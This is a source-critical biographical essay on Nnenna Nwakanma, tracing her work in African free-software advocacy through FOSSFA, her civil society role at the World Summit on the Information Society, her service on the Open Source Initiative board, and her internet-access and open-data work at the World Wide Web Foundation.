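# Nnenna Nwakanma: From Free Software in Africa to the World Wide Web Foundation

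## Who is Nnenna Nwakanma, and how did she enter internet policy?

Nnenna Nwakanma is a Nigerian advocate of free software, open data and affordable internet access who has lived for many years in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. Her biographers count her among the founders of the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa (FOSSFA). She sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source licences. From 2013 she worked for the World Wide Web Foundation, which the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, founded to promote an open web for everyone. SwissCognitive's more recent profile, *Nnenna Nwakanma*, describes her as a strategist for digital policy, advocacy and cooperation.

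Nwakanma's career is a useful way to follow African digital policy because she was present, in person or on mailing lists, for many of its debates from the early 2000s on. Much of the debate was about who should pay to connect poor countries and who may speak for people who cannot attend meetings.

Free and open-source software (FOSS) is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it, including its source code, the text that programmers write. ICT for development (ICT4D) is the use of information and communication technology for social and economic development. Enthusiasm for ICT4D was still new when Nwakanma entered the field. David Souter, a visiting professor at the University of Strathclyde, recalled in *African Participation in WSIS* (2004) that before the mid-1990s most development specialists saw little value in such technology for their work. He wrote the review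 for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, and it is the best outside check on what Nwakanma wrote about the same events.

### Education and early jobs

Nnenna Nwakanma has bachelor's degrees in social sciences, history and English and a master's in international relations and law, according to *Nnenna Nwakanma*, a 2009 profile on a blog about Igbo people. None of the degrees in her biographies is in computing. After her studies, she did information and documentation work for development organisations, including the Home Health Education Service, a Helen Keller organisation and the African Development Bank. By 2009 she also had her own consultancy, nnenna.org. Its clients were governments, donors, non-governmental organisations and businesses, according to *Nwakanma Nnenna*, a speaker biography from the Internet Governance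 Forum, the annual UN forum on internet policy.

Hardly any sources date the jobs in this account, and later writers copied earlier ones. The IGF biography still contains the link numbers from an online encyclopedia entry, so its agreement with that entry is not independent evidence.

Nwakanma was probably born in 1975, the year reference sites give. In the rough transcript of a podcast interview, So This Is My Why's *Creating a Free & Open Internet for All*, she says she was born on a Wednesday in March "in the middle of 1970". Since March is not mid-year, the transcript has probably lost an "s" from "1970s", which would fit 1975. A few lines later, though, she talks of "the early seventies".

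Both early biographies name her employer as the "Helen Keller Foundation", and the IGF version gives her title as Information Officer for Africa. That title better fits Helen Keller International, a New York charity with health programmes in many African countries, but neither biography gives the dates or office needed to confirm this. Her connection to the African Development Bank also appears looser in the later account. The 2009 profile places her work "within" the bank, while *Nnenna Nwakanma* (2018), from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB, describes her as working closely with it.

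The claim of 15 years at the United Nations is easier to settle. CCCB credited her with over 15 years' experience working *with* the UN, on the information society, gender and digital equality, and some later accounts turned that into working *for* it. Counting back from 2018 leads to about 2003, the year of the UN's first summit on digital policy. For much of the time since then she was a consultant, and for the last five years an employee of the World Wide Web Foundation. Answering a UN questionnaire in July 2013, Nwakanma (2013) put herself down as non-government and civil society, with an Abidjan address and nnenna.org first among her affiliations. So the 15 years are years of collaboration. (The IGF filed her under "private sector", which is a fair reminder that a consultant with a cause fits neither box well.)

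How Nwakanma discovered the internet explains more about her later arguments than the list of employers does. She grew up in a village without electricity or telephones. At college, she told the podcast, she would ring a contact on a Sunday, the contact would send word to the village, and her father would come to the telephone the next Sunday. He was also the village letter-writer. He wrote down what neighbours wanted to tell their relatives, took the letters to the post office and brought back the replies. Nwakanma opened a Yahoo account for him and taught him to use it, and he went home and taught others.

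Once she heard nothing from him for two weeks. His usual cyber café had closed, and he believed that his password worked only on its computers, as a post-office box opens only at one post office. She tells this as a funny story, but it contains most of her later argument. The village had a connection within reach and a man who could read and write, but the messages stopped because nobody had explained how his account worked. Everyone else in the village also relied on one literate person to pass on their words, and she would worry about the same arrangement again in African civil society.

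### How African civil society organised for the summit

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) drew Nwakanma into internet policy. The UN held it in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Delegates did most of the work beforehand, negotiating the texts over many months at regional conferences and then at Preparatory Committees (PrepComs), and heads of state endorsed the result. A group that wanted a sentence in the final declaration had to keep sending people to the PrepComs.

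Civil society also had to win admission to the negotiations. WSIS was an early large trial of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in making policy. Many governments disliked the idea because they believed only governments can represent sovereign nations. According to Souter, the dispute over admission took up much of the PrepComs' time and drew civil society's energy away from the substance of the texts.

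Africa started well, holding the first of the regional conferences in Bamako, Mali, in May 2002. Ministers there set up a coordinating body with five seats for governments, three for civil society and two for the private sector, according to *Pan African Civil Society on Information Society History* (2016), an account that a Nigerian blogger reposted. But going first was also a disadvantage. Souter pointed out that Africa stated its position before there were any drafts, and had no second continental conference at which to respond to them.

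Civil society groups made their own submissions. Africa Civil Society Organizations' *Contributions to the working documents for the Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003) argued that the digital divide is first of all social, economic and political, and asked for attention to illiteracy and debt cancellation. The number of Africans attending through accredited non-governmental organisations rose from 12 at the first PrepCom to 59 at the second and 75 at the third. But Souter could identify only 12 people from civil society among the 892 official African delegates in Geneva.

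This led to the African Civil Society for the Information Society (ACSIS), a continental network of such groups. Nwakanma placed its founding in Geneva in one text and in Tunis in another. Both accounts fit the reposted history, in which delegates elected the network's officers in Geneva in December 2003 and the official launch followed in Tunis in April 2004.

For ACSIS's first anniversary, Nwakanma wrote *ACSIS is One !* (2005), a message to the summit's civil society mailing list that gives the most detailed list of what the network did. ACSIS members headed three of the summit's international civil society caucuses, those on youth, media, and science and technology. The network brought the international civil society bureau to Africa for its first meeting outside Geneva, held online consultations on internet governance and finance, and ran a civil society forum ahead of the second African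 regional conference, in Accra in early 2005. Much of the rest was still being planned. ACSIS had a constitution and three action plans, the longest running to 2015, but no host country or secretariat. Because an insider wrote it for an anniversary, the account is probably flattering. It also lists some twenty partners, from UNESCO to the government of Niger, but not what any of them contributed.

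The mailing-list archive is the best record of her own part. *Accra kicks off with High level training for Civil Society participants* (2005) lists her as the contact for the Accra training day that January. In April she used *Africa and the WSIS* (2005) to call for chapters for a handbook that ACSIS was preparing with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, and in June she used *Abuja* (2005) to circulate the agenda of a forum in the Nigerian capital. These messages are solid evidence that she was working week by week as an organiser and go-between. Her title of co-founder rests on biographies, as does her role in a sister body, the Africa Network of Information Society Actors, which the 2009 profile mentions without describing. FOSSFA grew out of the same summit preparations.

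### The Digital Solidarity Fund

President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed the Digital Solidarity Fund in 2003 to pay for technology in poor countries without waiting for aid budgets. *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*, by the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that managed the summit's first phase, explains how it would work. A public authority or company buying computers or network services would include a "digital solidarity clause" in its call for bids, and the winning bidder would pay 1 per cent of the contract to the fund out of its profit margin. The scheme was voluntary, and the city of Geneva adopted it on 1 January 2005.

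Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity* reported that at the launch the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, promised money for projects in local communities as well as infrastructure. The rules reserved 60 per cent for the least developed countries. Projects included telemedicine, distance teaching and the reuse of second-hand computers.

According to Souter, rich countries feared that the fund would draw aid away from more proven uses, and they saw neither clear objectives nor the need for another institution. The Geneva summit therefore ended with a "Digital Solidarity Agenda" instead of a fund, as the Mail & Guardian's *Africa wants more than IT promises* (2003) reported. The UN set up a task force to study the question, but Wade and a few European cities went ahead anyway and inaugurated the fund on 14 March 2005.

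Two days before that, Nwakanma convened a briefing for civil society at the fund's offices in Geneva. In her *Digital Solidarity Report* (2005), she reported two claims that the fund's vice president, Amadou Top, made at the meeting, and questioned neither. He said that the UN task force had validated the fund by finding existing finance inadequate, and that the public would be able to follow the fund's accounts online. GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* is less favourable. It says the founders did not wait for the task force's endorsement, and that the task force's main conclusion concerned the role of public finance in general. The audience at the briefing asked how the fund would make decisions, who represented indigenous people and the diaspora, and what its policy on free software was. The fund had no real policy on free software, and the answer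 given was that it would choose the best option case by case.

The fund exhibited 111 projects at the Tunis summit, according to APC. *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017) reports that the fund raised only US$6.4 million in almost four years and that its secretariat closed on 26 January 2009. The paper attributes the shortfall to the absence of most Northern countries, which buy most of the equipment, and to the fact that contributions were voluntary.

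Several biographies call Nwakanma a vice president of the fund. Her own report gives that title to Top and lists her as "ACSIS, Board member", which could mean a seat on either board. The 2009 profile says she represented African civil society on the fund, which is the safest description. She may have become vice president later, but the biographies give no date.

### Her 2005 chapter on African civil society

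Nwakanma's fullest argument from these years is "African civil society and WSIS: So far… not too far…", a three-page chapter in a 2005 collection on the summit. She structures it around Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", with headings for coming and seeing, and then admits that "we are yet to conquer".

Her account begins with African efforts that came years before the UN summit. In 1995, African ministers meeting in Addis Ababa adopted a resolution on building an "information highway", which led to the African Information Society Initiative. She then credits Tunisian civil society with the idea for the summit, but this is doubtful, since Souter traces it to a resolution of the ITU's conference of member states. Her figures for Bamako are also higher than Souter's. She gives about 2,000 participants and 51 African countries, while he gives 1,785 registrations (1,095 of them from Mali)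 and 49 countries.

Her best passage describes who got to Geneva. She first writes that it was the few who could get scholarships, then corrects this to the few who could also get Swiss and transit visas, and finally excludes those who had the money and the visa but not one of the rationed entry cards. She is joking, but she is also making an argument about representation. None of these requirements has anything to do with whom a person speaks for, yet the people who met them all became "African civil society". Souter's review supports her account of the shortage of money. He also faults the groups themselves for giving too many responsibilities to too few people, with unclear objectives and little planning, though his evidence on that point is thin because few participants returned the questionnaires.

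Nwakanma makes modest claims about African civil society's influence. She says African groups wrote a position paper, international civil society took it into account, and some of it "meandered" into the official texts. Souter is more sceptical, arguing that negotiators tended to add every proposal, so finding one's priorities in the final documents proves little about persuasion. APC was more positive in a later submission to the UN's twenty-year review of the summit. It said African governments' submissions reflected civil society priorities to a significant extent, thanks to a regional caucus that kept meeting. APC had taken part in the process it was describing, but the two judgements can both be true, because a government may adopt a demand that then becomes just one item in the summit's long list.

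The chapter is mainly about partnership. Nwakanma reasons that governments, business and civil society each have their own expertise, so joint work should last longer and leave fewer people out. But she saw that civil society was the weakest partner. It depended on the other two for money, so they did not find it credible. They also saw it as a perpetual critic, and she passes on the advice that it should learn to negotiate. Yet partnership can threaten civil society's independence, and civil society had more backing abroad than at home.

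She derives civil society's tasks from this. It should act as an intermediary between governments and the population, help evaluate development programmes, and serve as a watchdog over companies. Groups that work on technology should join with those that do not. Recognition at national and regional level should come first, because international legitimacy follows from it. Souter found that most African delegations arrived with little national consultation behind them, which supports that order. He also found hardly any dialogue between civil society and African technology firms, a gap that she points out too.

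She does not resolve the problem of funding. A watchdog that depends on grants from those it monitors has a conflict of interest that better organisation will not remove, and the chapter proposes no other source of income. She also does not mention women's representation, although fewer than one in five of Africa's official delegates in Geneva were women and gender later became a large part of her work. She ends by warning that launching a network such as ACSIS is not enough without action and results.

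### The "mirage" of South–South cooperation

She was blunter in a talk on South–South cooperation in ICT4D, recorded in a listener's notes, the Institute of Network Cultures' *Opening Night*. She asked the audience where in Africa "the South" is, suggesting countries such as South Africa, Senegal, Kenya, Mauritius and Tunisia, then asked who had been there, why, and for how long. She argued that "South" is too vague a term to base an alliance on. Souter had raised a similar doubt, asking whether such a diverse continent needed a common position at all.

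She described alliances at the summit as often opportunistic. Organisations came with an agenda and looked for partners to fit it, and whoever was present spoke for everyone. She said donors fixed a project's outcomes before it began and rejected any others, even those that matched reality on the ground, which made NGOs the donors' operational arms. The notes also record her as saying that results matter more than the effect on human lives, but in context this is surely a complaint about how donors think.

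Her sharpest criticism was that people had come to take the summit's term "information society" to mean "internet society", which was false for most Africans at the time. She held that the worst mistake in ICT4D is to think that the internet includes everybody, when cost and language keep so many out. Souter's review also supports her caution, because he found little solid research on whether technology projects narrowed or widened the gap between rich and poor.

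During the discussion, someone raised the issue of representation. The notes don't separate the question from the answer, so it is unclear whether Nwakanma was the one who said, "Do we really need representation?" If she did, she was doubting one of her own network's purposes. According to her chapter, the network's charter included representing African civil society to the outside world.

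## What was FOSSFA, and what did she do for free software?

FOSSFA grew out of a November 2002 workshop in Addis Ababa, where APC gathered more than 80 people at the UN Economic Commission for Africa to discuss civil society's role in ICT policy, according to the organisers' press release, *Viva African Civil Society Building an Inclusive Information Society!* (2002). Participants also concluded that Africa needed open-source software, according to ICANNWiki's *FOSSFA*. This led to an Open Source Task Force for Africa, meant to connect the people and organisations already working on such software.

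Three months later, the organisers turned the task force into a foundation, with its secretariat in Nairobi. They launched it in Geneva at the summit's second PrepCom, which ITU's *Newsroom* dates to 17–28 February 2003. Dozens of Africans from non-governmental organisations were already there for the negotiations. eGov's *Foss Usage in Africa* (2004) says the 53 member states of a committee of the UN commission endorsed FOSSFA as Africa's open-source foundation. The endorsement gave FOSSFA some standing with governments but did not oblige anyone to use the software it promoted.

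FOSSFA took longer to settle its own structure. It began as a private company and was still becoming a public institution in January 2006, according to *Fossfa HQ moves to SA* (Glazier, 2006). Nhlanhla Mabaso, who headed an open-source centre in South Africa, told Glazier that private companies often get caught up in shareholders' interests and competition. The secretariat moved to a new country every two years, which spread the work but can't have helped continuity. Members adopted a constitution and elected a new council only in February 2006, according to a newsletter from the South African technology site Tectonic (2006).

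### The economic case, and Microsoft's offer

IT World Canada's *Foundation aims to spur open source in Africa*, a report on the 2003 launch, gives the best account of what FOSSFA's supporters hoped for. The foundation's co-ordinator, Bildad Kagai, wanted programmers from across the continent to meet through it and develop solutions "from within rather than from without". He expected huge savings for governments and new jobs, though he admitted the picture was still "a bit fuzzy".

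The savings were easiest to see in South Africa, whose government spent 3 billion rand (US$352 million) a year on licences for proprietary software, whose owners restrict its use and keep the source code private. Mojalefa Moseki, chief information officer of the state's IT agency, argued that money spent on open-source applications would stay in the country because most of the suppliers were local companies. Senegal had much less to save, since its administration spent only about $1 million a year on software, according to an adviser to its president.

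The 3 billion rand is also the most South Africa could save on licences, and even that is optimistic, because a government that drops a licence still has to move its files, retrain its staff and pay someone to fix problems. Moseki's point about local companies is a partial answer, since money spent on support can at least employ people nearby.

The argument about skills is that students can learn from the source code of working free software, whatever licences cost. Rishab Ghosh of Maastricht University gave this some support at FOSSFA's 2006 conference, where he said that individuals still wrote most free software and that the vast majority of them did it mainly to learn. Africans needed an internet connection to join them, though, and at the same conference Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of the Ubuntu version of the free operating system Linux, complained that telecoms monopolies were keeping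 affordable bandwidth from the continent.

Microsoft countered the cost argument in May 2002, when it agreed to give all 32,000 public schools in South Africa free and perpetual use of selected products, including its Office suite, Windows upgrades and server software. It made similar offers to Nigeria's government. This was a good deal for a headteacher with no budget, and free software's advocates could no longer argue from price. They could still say that a donated program teaches pupils to depend on one company, which will charge them when they leave school, and does nothing for local programmers.

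SchoolNet Namibia, a volunteer organisation that connected schools and ran its system entirely on Linux, turned down Microsoft's offer of software and networking hardware in November 2002. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Africa* (2002) includes a statement SchoolNet issued from Addis Ababa during the workshop. So at least one group close to FOSSFA's beginnings cared about more than price. But unlike most schools, SchoolNet had already built a working alternative.

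A field study by the Dutch development organisation Hivos gives the case less support. As eGov reported, the Hivos researcher visited 26 partner organisations in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda and found only one using open-source software, to catalogue its library. Ten had heard of it, but usually knew little beyond the name Linux. Most of the organisations used unlicensed copies of software, often without knowing that this was illegal, and were quite satisfied with them. Because they paid nothing for these copies, free software could hardly save them money.

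Those who knew of the alternatives worried about exchanging files with partners, finding support, and using more difficult programs. Outside the big cities, support could be hard to find even for Microsoft products. The study still concluded that several organisations could switch safely. It suggested starting with servers, where local experts had most experience, and called on Hivos to help pay for training because migration would cost money at first.

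These findings weaken the cost argument much more for small charities than for finance ministries, which do pay for licences. FOSSFA's plan to start with government, health and education was therefore sensible. Not all governments were ready to adopt open-source software widely, though. Ghana was considering it only for education, research and the less critical parts of its civil service.

### Did Nwakanma co-found it?

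The 2003 launch report quotes Kagai but does not name Nwakanma. eGov's history from the following year names no founders. In November 2005, *Reporting from WSIS* (Bajwa, 2005) listed Nicholas Kimolo as "Co-Founder, FOSSFA". Fouad Riaz Bajwa, who helped found a similar body in Pakistan, was then planning a global free-software organisation with Kimolo and an Iranian colleague. Kagai was probably a founder too, but this is a guess based on the job he held at the launch.

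The claim that Nwakanma co-founded FOSSFA comes mostly from later biographies. Her Internet Governance Forum profile calls her "the co-founder", as if there had been only one, but it also carries over links from an encyclopedia. The Web Foundation (2013) repeated the claim when it hired her and said the founding was "in recent years", although FOSSFA was then about a decade old.

Her own account, in an interview in the Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma on the Web in Africa* (2015), is better evidence. The interviewer addressed her as a co-founder and asked what FOSSFA was for. She answered "African Development" and recalled the time "when we met in Addis Ababa, in 2002". Her "we" suggests she was at the workshop where the idea began, but she was speaking thirteen years later, and the interviewer had already called her a co-founder.

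Nwakanma was probably one of several people who started FOSSFA, so it is more accurate to call her "a co-founder" than "the co-founder". A signed charter or a list of the task force's members would show whether she was. Her later work as chair of its council is much better documented.

### Chairing FOSSFA

FOSSFA's members elected a council at their conference, Idlelo, and the foundation's executive came from that council. Idlelo is a Xhosa word for a common grazing ground, which suits software that everyone may use. The first conference, in Cape Town in 2004, drew 250 delegates. Mabaso was pleased with the second, in Nairobi in 2006, but he told Haarhoff (2006), in *Inching toward open source*, that Africa still had "a long way to go" in putting free software to use.

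More than 400 people came to the third, in Dakar on 16–20 March 2008, according to Linux Magazine's *Making the Knowledge Economy Work for Africa*, which lists Nwakanma as council chair. The emphasis was on business. The German training organisation InWEnt sponsored the work on skills and helped FOSSFA run sessions on business models. Small technology firms and IT associations joined the usual public officials and activists. Jon "maddog" Hall, a well-known Linux advocate, explained how to earn a living from free software by selling it as a service. Google's Zaheda Bhorat pointed out that few Africans took part in the company's Summer of Code, which paid 1,500 students a year to work on open-source projects.

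The conference also produced FOSSFA's most pointed political statement, *Idlelo 3* (2008), which concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets. National standards bodies were about to vote on whether to make OOXML an international standard. *Idlelo 3* uses the name "Open Office Extended Markup Language", which is confusing because OpenOffice was the free competitor to Microsoft's suite. A shared standard matters because a government can't easily switch to another company's software if its archives open properly in only one company's program.

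FOSSFA objected mainly to how African countries had reached their positions. It said that they had voted yes without thorough discussion, and that few Africans had attended the last meeting on the ballot. Eight African countries could vote on 29 March, among them Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and South Africa. FOSSFA asked those that had voted yes to abstain, to allow a proper debate. The request came only nine days before the vote, and the format became an international standard anyway.

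The same statement criticised governments for signing confidential agreements with software companies. Under such agreements, a ministry could commit a whole country to one supplier without the public seeing the terms. This seems a stronger argument than the one about licence costs, since it holds even if the proprietary product is cheaper or better. The statement does not quote Nwakanma, so it shows the foundation's position more than her own, but it continues a theme of her 2005 chapter, that decisions about Africa suffer when few Africans take part in them. African participation in technical standards remained low after the OOXML dispute. The *2022 African Open Source Technical Report* (2022) counted only 15 African contributions among the 9,170 documents in the main series of internet standards papers.

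FOSSFA's largest plan during her time as chair was FOSSWAY, short for FOSS Advocacy for West Africa. The Open Source Initiative's *FOSS advocacy in Africa receives a big boost* (2009) described it as a one-million-dollar project and announced a grant of unspecified size towards it from the Open Society Initiative for West Africa, part of George Soros's network of foundations. The project was to start in January 2009 and include research, training, competitions, roadshows, media campaigns, and lobbying on policy and standards. Nwakanma said she hoped it would support businesses, schools and the media as well as policy advocacy.

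Nii Amon Dsane, who ran the secretariat, listed a study of the total cost of owning free software among the things FOSSFA had neglected or not covered enough. Total cost includes training, support and migration as well as the licence, so such a study would have provided the evidence that the savings argument had needed since 2003. ICANNWiki later listed FOSSWAY among FOSSFA's projects, but its entry describes the project's aims and gives no results.

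With InWEnt, FOSSFA also ran ict@innovation, a programme for small technology firms in eastern and southern Africa. It met representatives of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa to get free software into national ICT policies. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source is taking new turns in Africa* presents this change of approach as moving on from "raising dust". FOSSFA also worked with a technology institute in Accra and the family of the late open-source advocate Guido Sohne to set up a fellowship for young Africans, as the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing first Africa Open Source Fellowship in memory of Guido Sohne* reported.

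The foundation continued after Nwakanma gave up the chair. Accra hosted the fourth Idlelo, and Linux Today's *TLWIR 34 Africa Embraces Free Software* announced that Nigeria's communications minister would chair the next one. ICANNWiki lists Seun Ojedeji as council chair and Nwakanma as an ordinary member. Peregrine (2014) told Ojedeji in *Welcome to At-Large!* that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, had accepted FOSSFA in August 2014 as one of the groups that represent individual users. This is good evidence that FOSSFA was working in 2014, but it doesn't show whether the foundation is active today.

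Open-source development in Africa has changed since FOSSFA was founded. In 2003 South Africa led and Nigeria lagged. According to the *2022 African Open Source Technical Report*, South Africa still had more than half of the continent's open-source users around 2012, but Nigeria overtook it in 2019. OpenUK's *Open Source Africa Report* (2026) has a chapter on using Mojaloop, an open-source payment platform, to bring financial services to people without bank accounts. Crediting FOSSFA, let alone its chair, with any of this would require much more evidence.

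### On the board of the Open Source Initiative

Nwakanma joined the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 18 April 2007. According to *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, April 18, 2007*, the directors enlarged the board to ten seats, then unanimously approved a slate that gave her the new seat. Her biographers correctly say that she was elected, but only the sitting directors voted, and the OSI had no voting membership at the time. Danese Cooper, the OSI's secretary, later said that it had consciously tried to make the board more international, which probably helps explain why the directors chose Nwakanma.

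New directors served a trial year, and on 2 April 2008 the board reconfirmed Nwakanma to complete a full three-year term (Open Source Initiative, 2008). At the same meeting she took her clearest recorded position, casting the only vote against accepting Bruce Perens as a board candidate without the usual application. Perens, who had helped to found the OSI, was campaigning publicly to rejoin the board. Ghosh, by then a fellow director, proposed the motion, while noting that the board had received no messages of support. *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, April 2, 2008* also show four votes in favour and one abstention.

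The minutes do not give her reason. She may have objected to waiving a rule for one famous candidate, or she may not have wanted Perens on the board. It made no difference, because the board filled its two vacancies with Martin Michlmayr, a former leader of the Debian software project, and Harshad Gune, a teacher from Pune, India.

That July the directors met in Portland to discuss opening the organisation to members. They had invited 50 people to be the first, and 42 had accepted. *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Saturday, July 26, 2008* records that Nwakanma suggested developing criteria for selecting members from international regions, while Ghosh thought existing members should refer new ones. People recommend those they already know, and the board worried about missing talent unknown to the first members. Published criteria would give outsiders a standard to meet. Nwakanma's suggestion was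 in character, since she had seen in Geneva how much depended on who could get in.

She also gave a presentation in Portland on open source in African education. *Thursday, February 5th, 2009 (face-to-face)*, the minutes of a meeting in Brussels, records that she cited Idlelo, which she organised, as an example of educating policymakers. Licence reviews were scheduled for that morning, and she arrived at lunch. Her recorded contributions to the OSI concern education, outreach and membership rather than the licensing work it is best known for.

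Her term ended in the spring of 2010. She attended the election meeting by text chat. The directors made her an emeritus member from 1 April and named her a board observer. In *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Sunday, March 7, 2010*, her colleague Andrew Oliver put on record that he would miss her "positive participation".

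## What did she do at the World Wide Web Foundation?

Nwakanma joined the Web Foundation on 1 November 2013, three and a half years after leaving the OSI's board. She told So This Is My Why that her recruitment began in about 2012, when she wrote for a book the foundation had sponsored. In Stockholm that year she volunteered ideas for the web's 25th anniversary, and the foundation's chief executive later came to see her in Cape Town about a job they wanted to fill. The foundation asked her to help draft the job description for a policy post, then interviewed her. Some months later, while she was teaching in Durban, its staff told her they had hired someone else but still wanted her. The school in Durban was probably AfriSIG, the African School on Internet Governance, whose site has a profile of her. Nobody else has told this story, but it would explain why talks about a policy post led to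 a regional one.

She started as Regional Coordinator for Africa, based in Abidjan. Nweke (2013) reported in *Nnenna joins World Wide Web Foundation* that she would work on affordable access and on Web We Want, a campaign for human rights online. By May 2017 she was Senior Policy Manager (Economic Commission for Africa, 2017). She was Interim Policy Director by 2019 and Chief Web Advocate by the time of the podcast, probably in late 2021. Her biographers do not date the last appointment.

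She was probably the foundation's "Interim Policy Director", the title given in *Nnenna Nwakanma*, an undated biography from the Athena40 forum. The podcast's host introduced her as a "former interim director", which sounds as if she had run the whole foundation. The biography is an imperfect source, since it repeats the mistake about 15 years of working for the UN, but a copyist is more likely to drop a word from a title than to add one.

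### Speeches in Bali and São Paulo

On 22 October 2013, ten days before she started, Nwakanma spoke for civil society at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum in Bali. Chengetai Massango of the forum's secretariat introduced her by her new title, though Web Foundation (2013) still called her its "incoming" coordinator. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed the extent of US internet surveillance a few months earlier.

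Nwakanma spoke straight after the American envoy, Danny Sepulveda, in an order drawn by lot. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, *Opening Ceremony* (2013), he warned against using the news about surveillance to justify government control of the internet. He also credited the US government with proposing the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that the foundation hosted. Nwakanma objected to governments that cited public safety while widening their surveillance in a "rash and poorly considered" way. She ended by thanking the alliance's members, among others.

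She wanted human rights back at the centre of the forum's work. She remarked that every speaker that day had used the word "multistakeholder", and suggested measuring whether multistakeholder participation had delivered what its supporters promised. In her prepared text, *Internet Governance Forum opening ceremony speech* (Nwakanma, 2013), she also called for better policymaking at national level, "because that is where « home » is".

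Her main figure was that a basic broadband plan cost the average African almost two-thirds of a month's income. She did not say whether she meant a fixed line or a mobile plan, but it was probably a fixed line, which costs much more. She added that 24 countries had passed laws since May 2012 that could restrict speech online, violate privacy or punish people for what they posted.

Brazil responded to the surveillance story by hosting NETmundial, a meeting on the future of internet governance that opened in São Paulo on 23 April 2014. Around 800 people attended, and at least twice as many followed online, according to Open Legal Blog Archive. Nwakanma again spoke for civil society. The other speakers included President Dilma Rousseff, Tim Berners-Lee and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet and then worked for Google.

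She began with access, since two-thirds of the world's people were offline and only 16 per cent of Africans were online. She argued that the internet was becoming the main way to create wealth, so the right to development had to include social justice, and training a few people would not be enough. She asked the delegates to treat the internet as "public commons". (The official transcript, NETmundial's *Opening Ceremony* (2014), has "public comments", but her prepared text, in the Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma delivers keynote speech at opening ceremony of NETmundial* (2014), shows that she meant "commons".) On privacy, she quoted Rousseff's UN speech back to her, and she ended by thanking Snowden.

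Her most practical proposal was to spend part of domain name fees on internet governance. Her 2005 chapter had left open how civil society could stay independent of its funders. The fees would at least give it an income that no single donor could withdraw, but she did not say who would distribute the money.

The Open Legal Blog Archive's report called the speech "perhaps the most stirring" of the morning, and Rousseff complimented her on her "Bom dia". The speech's effect on the outcome is much harder to see. NETmundial's *Declaração Multissetorial de São Paulo* (2014) is a non-binding statement, and its preamble credits thousands of contributors. It affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, including privacy, and that mass surveillance undermines trust in the internet. But on surveillance it mostly asked for more dialogue, and it left net neutrality, the rule that networks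 must treat all traffic equally, for later discussion. It called for stable funding for the Internet Governance Forum from a wider range of donors, but not for a levy on domain names.

Rousseff signed the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's law on internet rights, at the same event. The law requires net neutrality, protects users' privacy, and originally made platforms liable for most user posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them. Opponents of surveillance were celebrating the law even though it also requires internet providers to keep connection records for a year. The podcast's host mentioned fierce opposition from telecoms companies, which wanted to charge more for access to high-bandwidth content.

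Nwakanma dated the signing to 24 April in the podcast, but *Brazil governance event raises expectations over Internet reform* (Mari, 2014) dates it to the 23rd. When the host asked how the foundation had helped, Nwakanma called the law the story of Rousseff, herself, Cerf and millions of others. In her speech at the time, she said only that civil society had followed the bill, and she congratulated the Brazilians. Rousseff thanked Alessandro Molon, the congressman who steered the bill through the lower house. Nwakanma was a well-placed supporter of the law, but there is no sign that she helped write it.

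### Open data in Africa

Open data is data published so that anyone may use and share it. Nwakanma worked on it mostly by bringing people together, and the Africa Data Consensus of March 2015 is the best-documented case. African heads of state had asked for a conference on the continent's "data revolution", and the organisers invited 17 "data communities", or groups with a shared interest in data, to contribute to a joint text. The foundation held the open-data community's workshop in Addis Ababa on 27 March, with almost 60 participants. In *Data for Africa, by Africa*, Bailur (2015), who led the foundation's open-data research, thanked Nwakanma for the "overall organisation". The group had until that evening to send its proposals to the drafting committee.

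*The Africa Data Consensus* (African Union and Economic Commission for Africa, 2015), in its final text, gave the open-data advocates what they most wanted. It states that official data belong to the people and should be open by default. It also states that governments should accept open data from outside groups as a source of national statistics, provided that an authorised body has accredited those groups. This condition could undo much of the promise, because each government chooses the body, which could then reject groups whose figures embarrass the government.

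African finance and planning ministers endorsed the conference's recommendations a few days later and promised adequate funds. Their own statement includes "openness" but not "open by default". Bailur found governments reluctant to look beyond official statistics. During the workshop, Tanzania passed a bill limiting published data to figures from its own statistics bureau.

Five months later Tanzania hosted the first Africa Open Data Conference, where the country's president praised openness as a way for people to hold governments to account. More than 400 people from over 30 countries attended, according to the World Bank's *Tanzania Conference Places Open Data at Center of Development Agenda* (2015). The bank says it organised the conference with the Tanzanian government. Talk Africa instead credits the Africa Open Data Collaborative with organising it, and lists the Web Foundation among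 many supporters.

The Africa Open Data Conference's (2017) plan for its second conference, in Accra in July 2017, lists Nwakanma on the continental advisory board, not the organising team. The organisers expected 600 people and basic costs of $350,000. They were less precise about the results they hoped for, leaving a placeholder in "X African countries have initiated work in open data". The Open Government Partnership's *#CAFDO2017* reported that Nwakanma led the first day of a conference for French-speaking countries in Burkina Faso in June 2017. She had participants work in small groups on which data mattered most for development and how to open them.

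The main sequel to the Consensus was the Africa Data Revolution Report, which the foundation published with two UN bodies and a research network in May 2017. According to Nakweya, the report studied ten countries and found little or no collaboration among data communities on development goals. The Consensus had called for such collaboration. At the launch, Nwakanma said that people wanted solutions to their problems more than they wanted data. That July, the Web Foundation's *To deliver development in Africa, data must be open* (2017) reported that sub-Saharan Africa lagged behind the rest of the world.

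### TechMousso

TechMousso, a 2016 competition in Abidjan, aimed to find data about women's lives and use it to develop solutions. "Mousso" means "woman" in Bambara. At an opening workshop, more than 60 people from government and civil society chose the problems. Every team had to include at least one woman. About 80 teams applied, 40 reached the semi-finals and 20 the final, and ten shared $25,000 in prizes.

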